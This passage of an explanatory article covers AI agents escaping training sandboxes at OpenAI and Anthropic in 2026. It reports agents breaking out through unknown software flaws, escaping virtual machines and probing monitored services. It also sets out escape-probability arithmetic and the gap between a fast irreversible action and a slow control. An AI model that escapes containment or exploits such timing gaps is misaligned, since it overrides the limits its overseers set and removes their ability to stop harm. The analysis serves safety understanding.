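These incidents may have happened because of faulty containment that engineers can repair. Anthropic's cases best support this reading. The connection was already open, so the models didn't have to break out, and the company believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who says that sandboxing is harder than it sounds but still tractable.

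On the other reading, nobody can assume that a sandbox is closed to an agent that keeps probing it. In July, the agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about, and the September incident came after OpenAI had already tightened its controls. Running more agents makes an escape more likely, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands in July. If each of 30,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, engineers would have to reduce the chance for each agent to about 1 in 3 million. If the agents can communicate, one agent's escape may be enough to let all the others out.

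OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of its own agents attack them, with mixed results. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes another finding, that the agents discovered weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had some outside connection. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on. OpenAI gave the agents code and configuration details, which made the test harder on the defences than ordinary training would be. It has since fixed many of the faults, although Diario TI notes that outside evaluators haven't verified all the repairs.

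The two readings can be reconciled, because engineers can make escape less likely by closing each gap they find, but they can't prove that they have found the last one. A shield can block only the dangers its model includes, and the model can't include a software flaw that nobody knows about. The water tank's shield also had an advantage over a sandbox, because its agent could only open or close a valve, while a software agent can probe the barrier itself as part of its exploration.

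Cutting every connection would remove most of these routes. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has pointed out that this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI keeps some connections for running and monitoring its experiments. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone and adds monitoring, alignment training and other controls. These layers reduce the harm from an escape only if they act before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending a message in the first second when the control takes up to 35 seconds to work.
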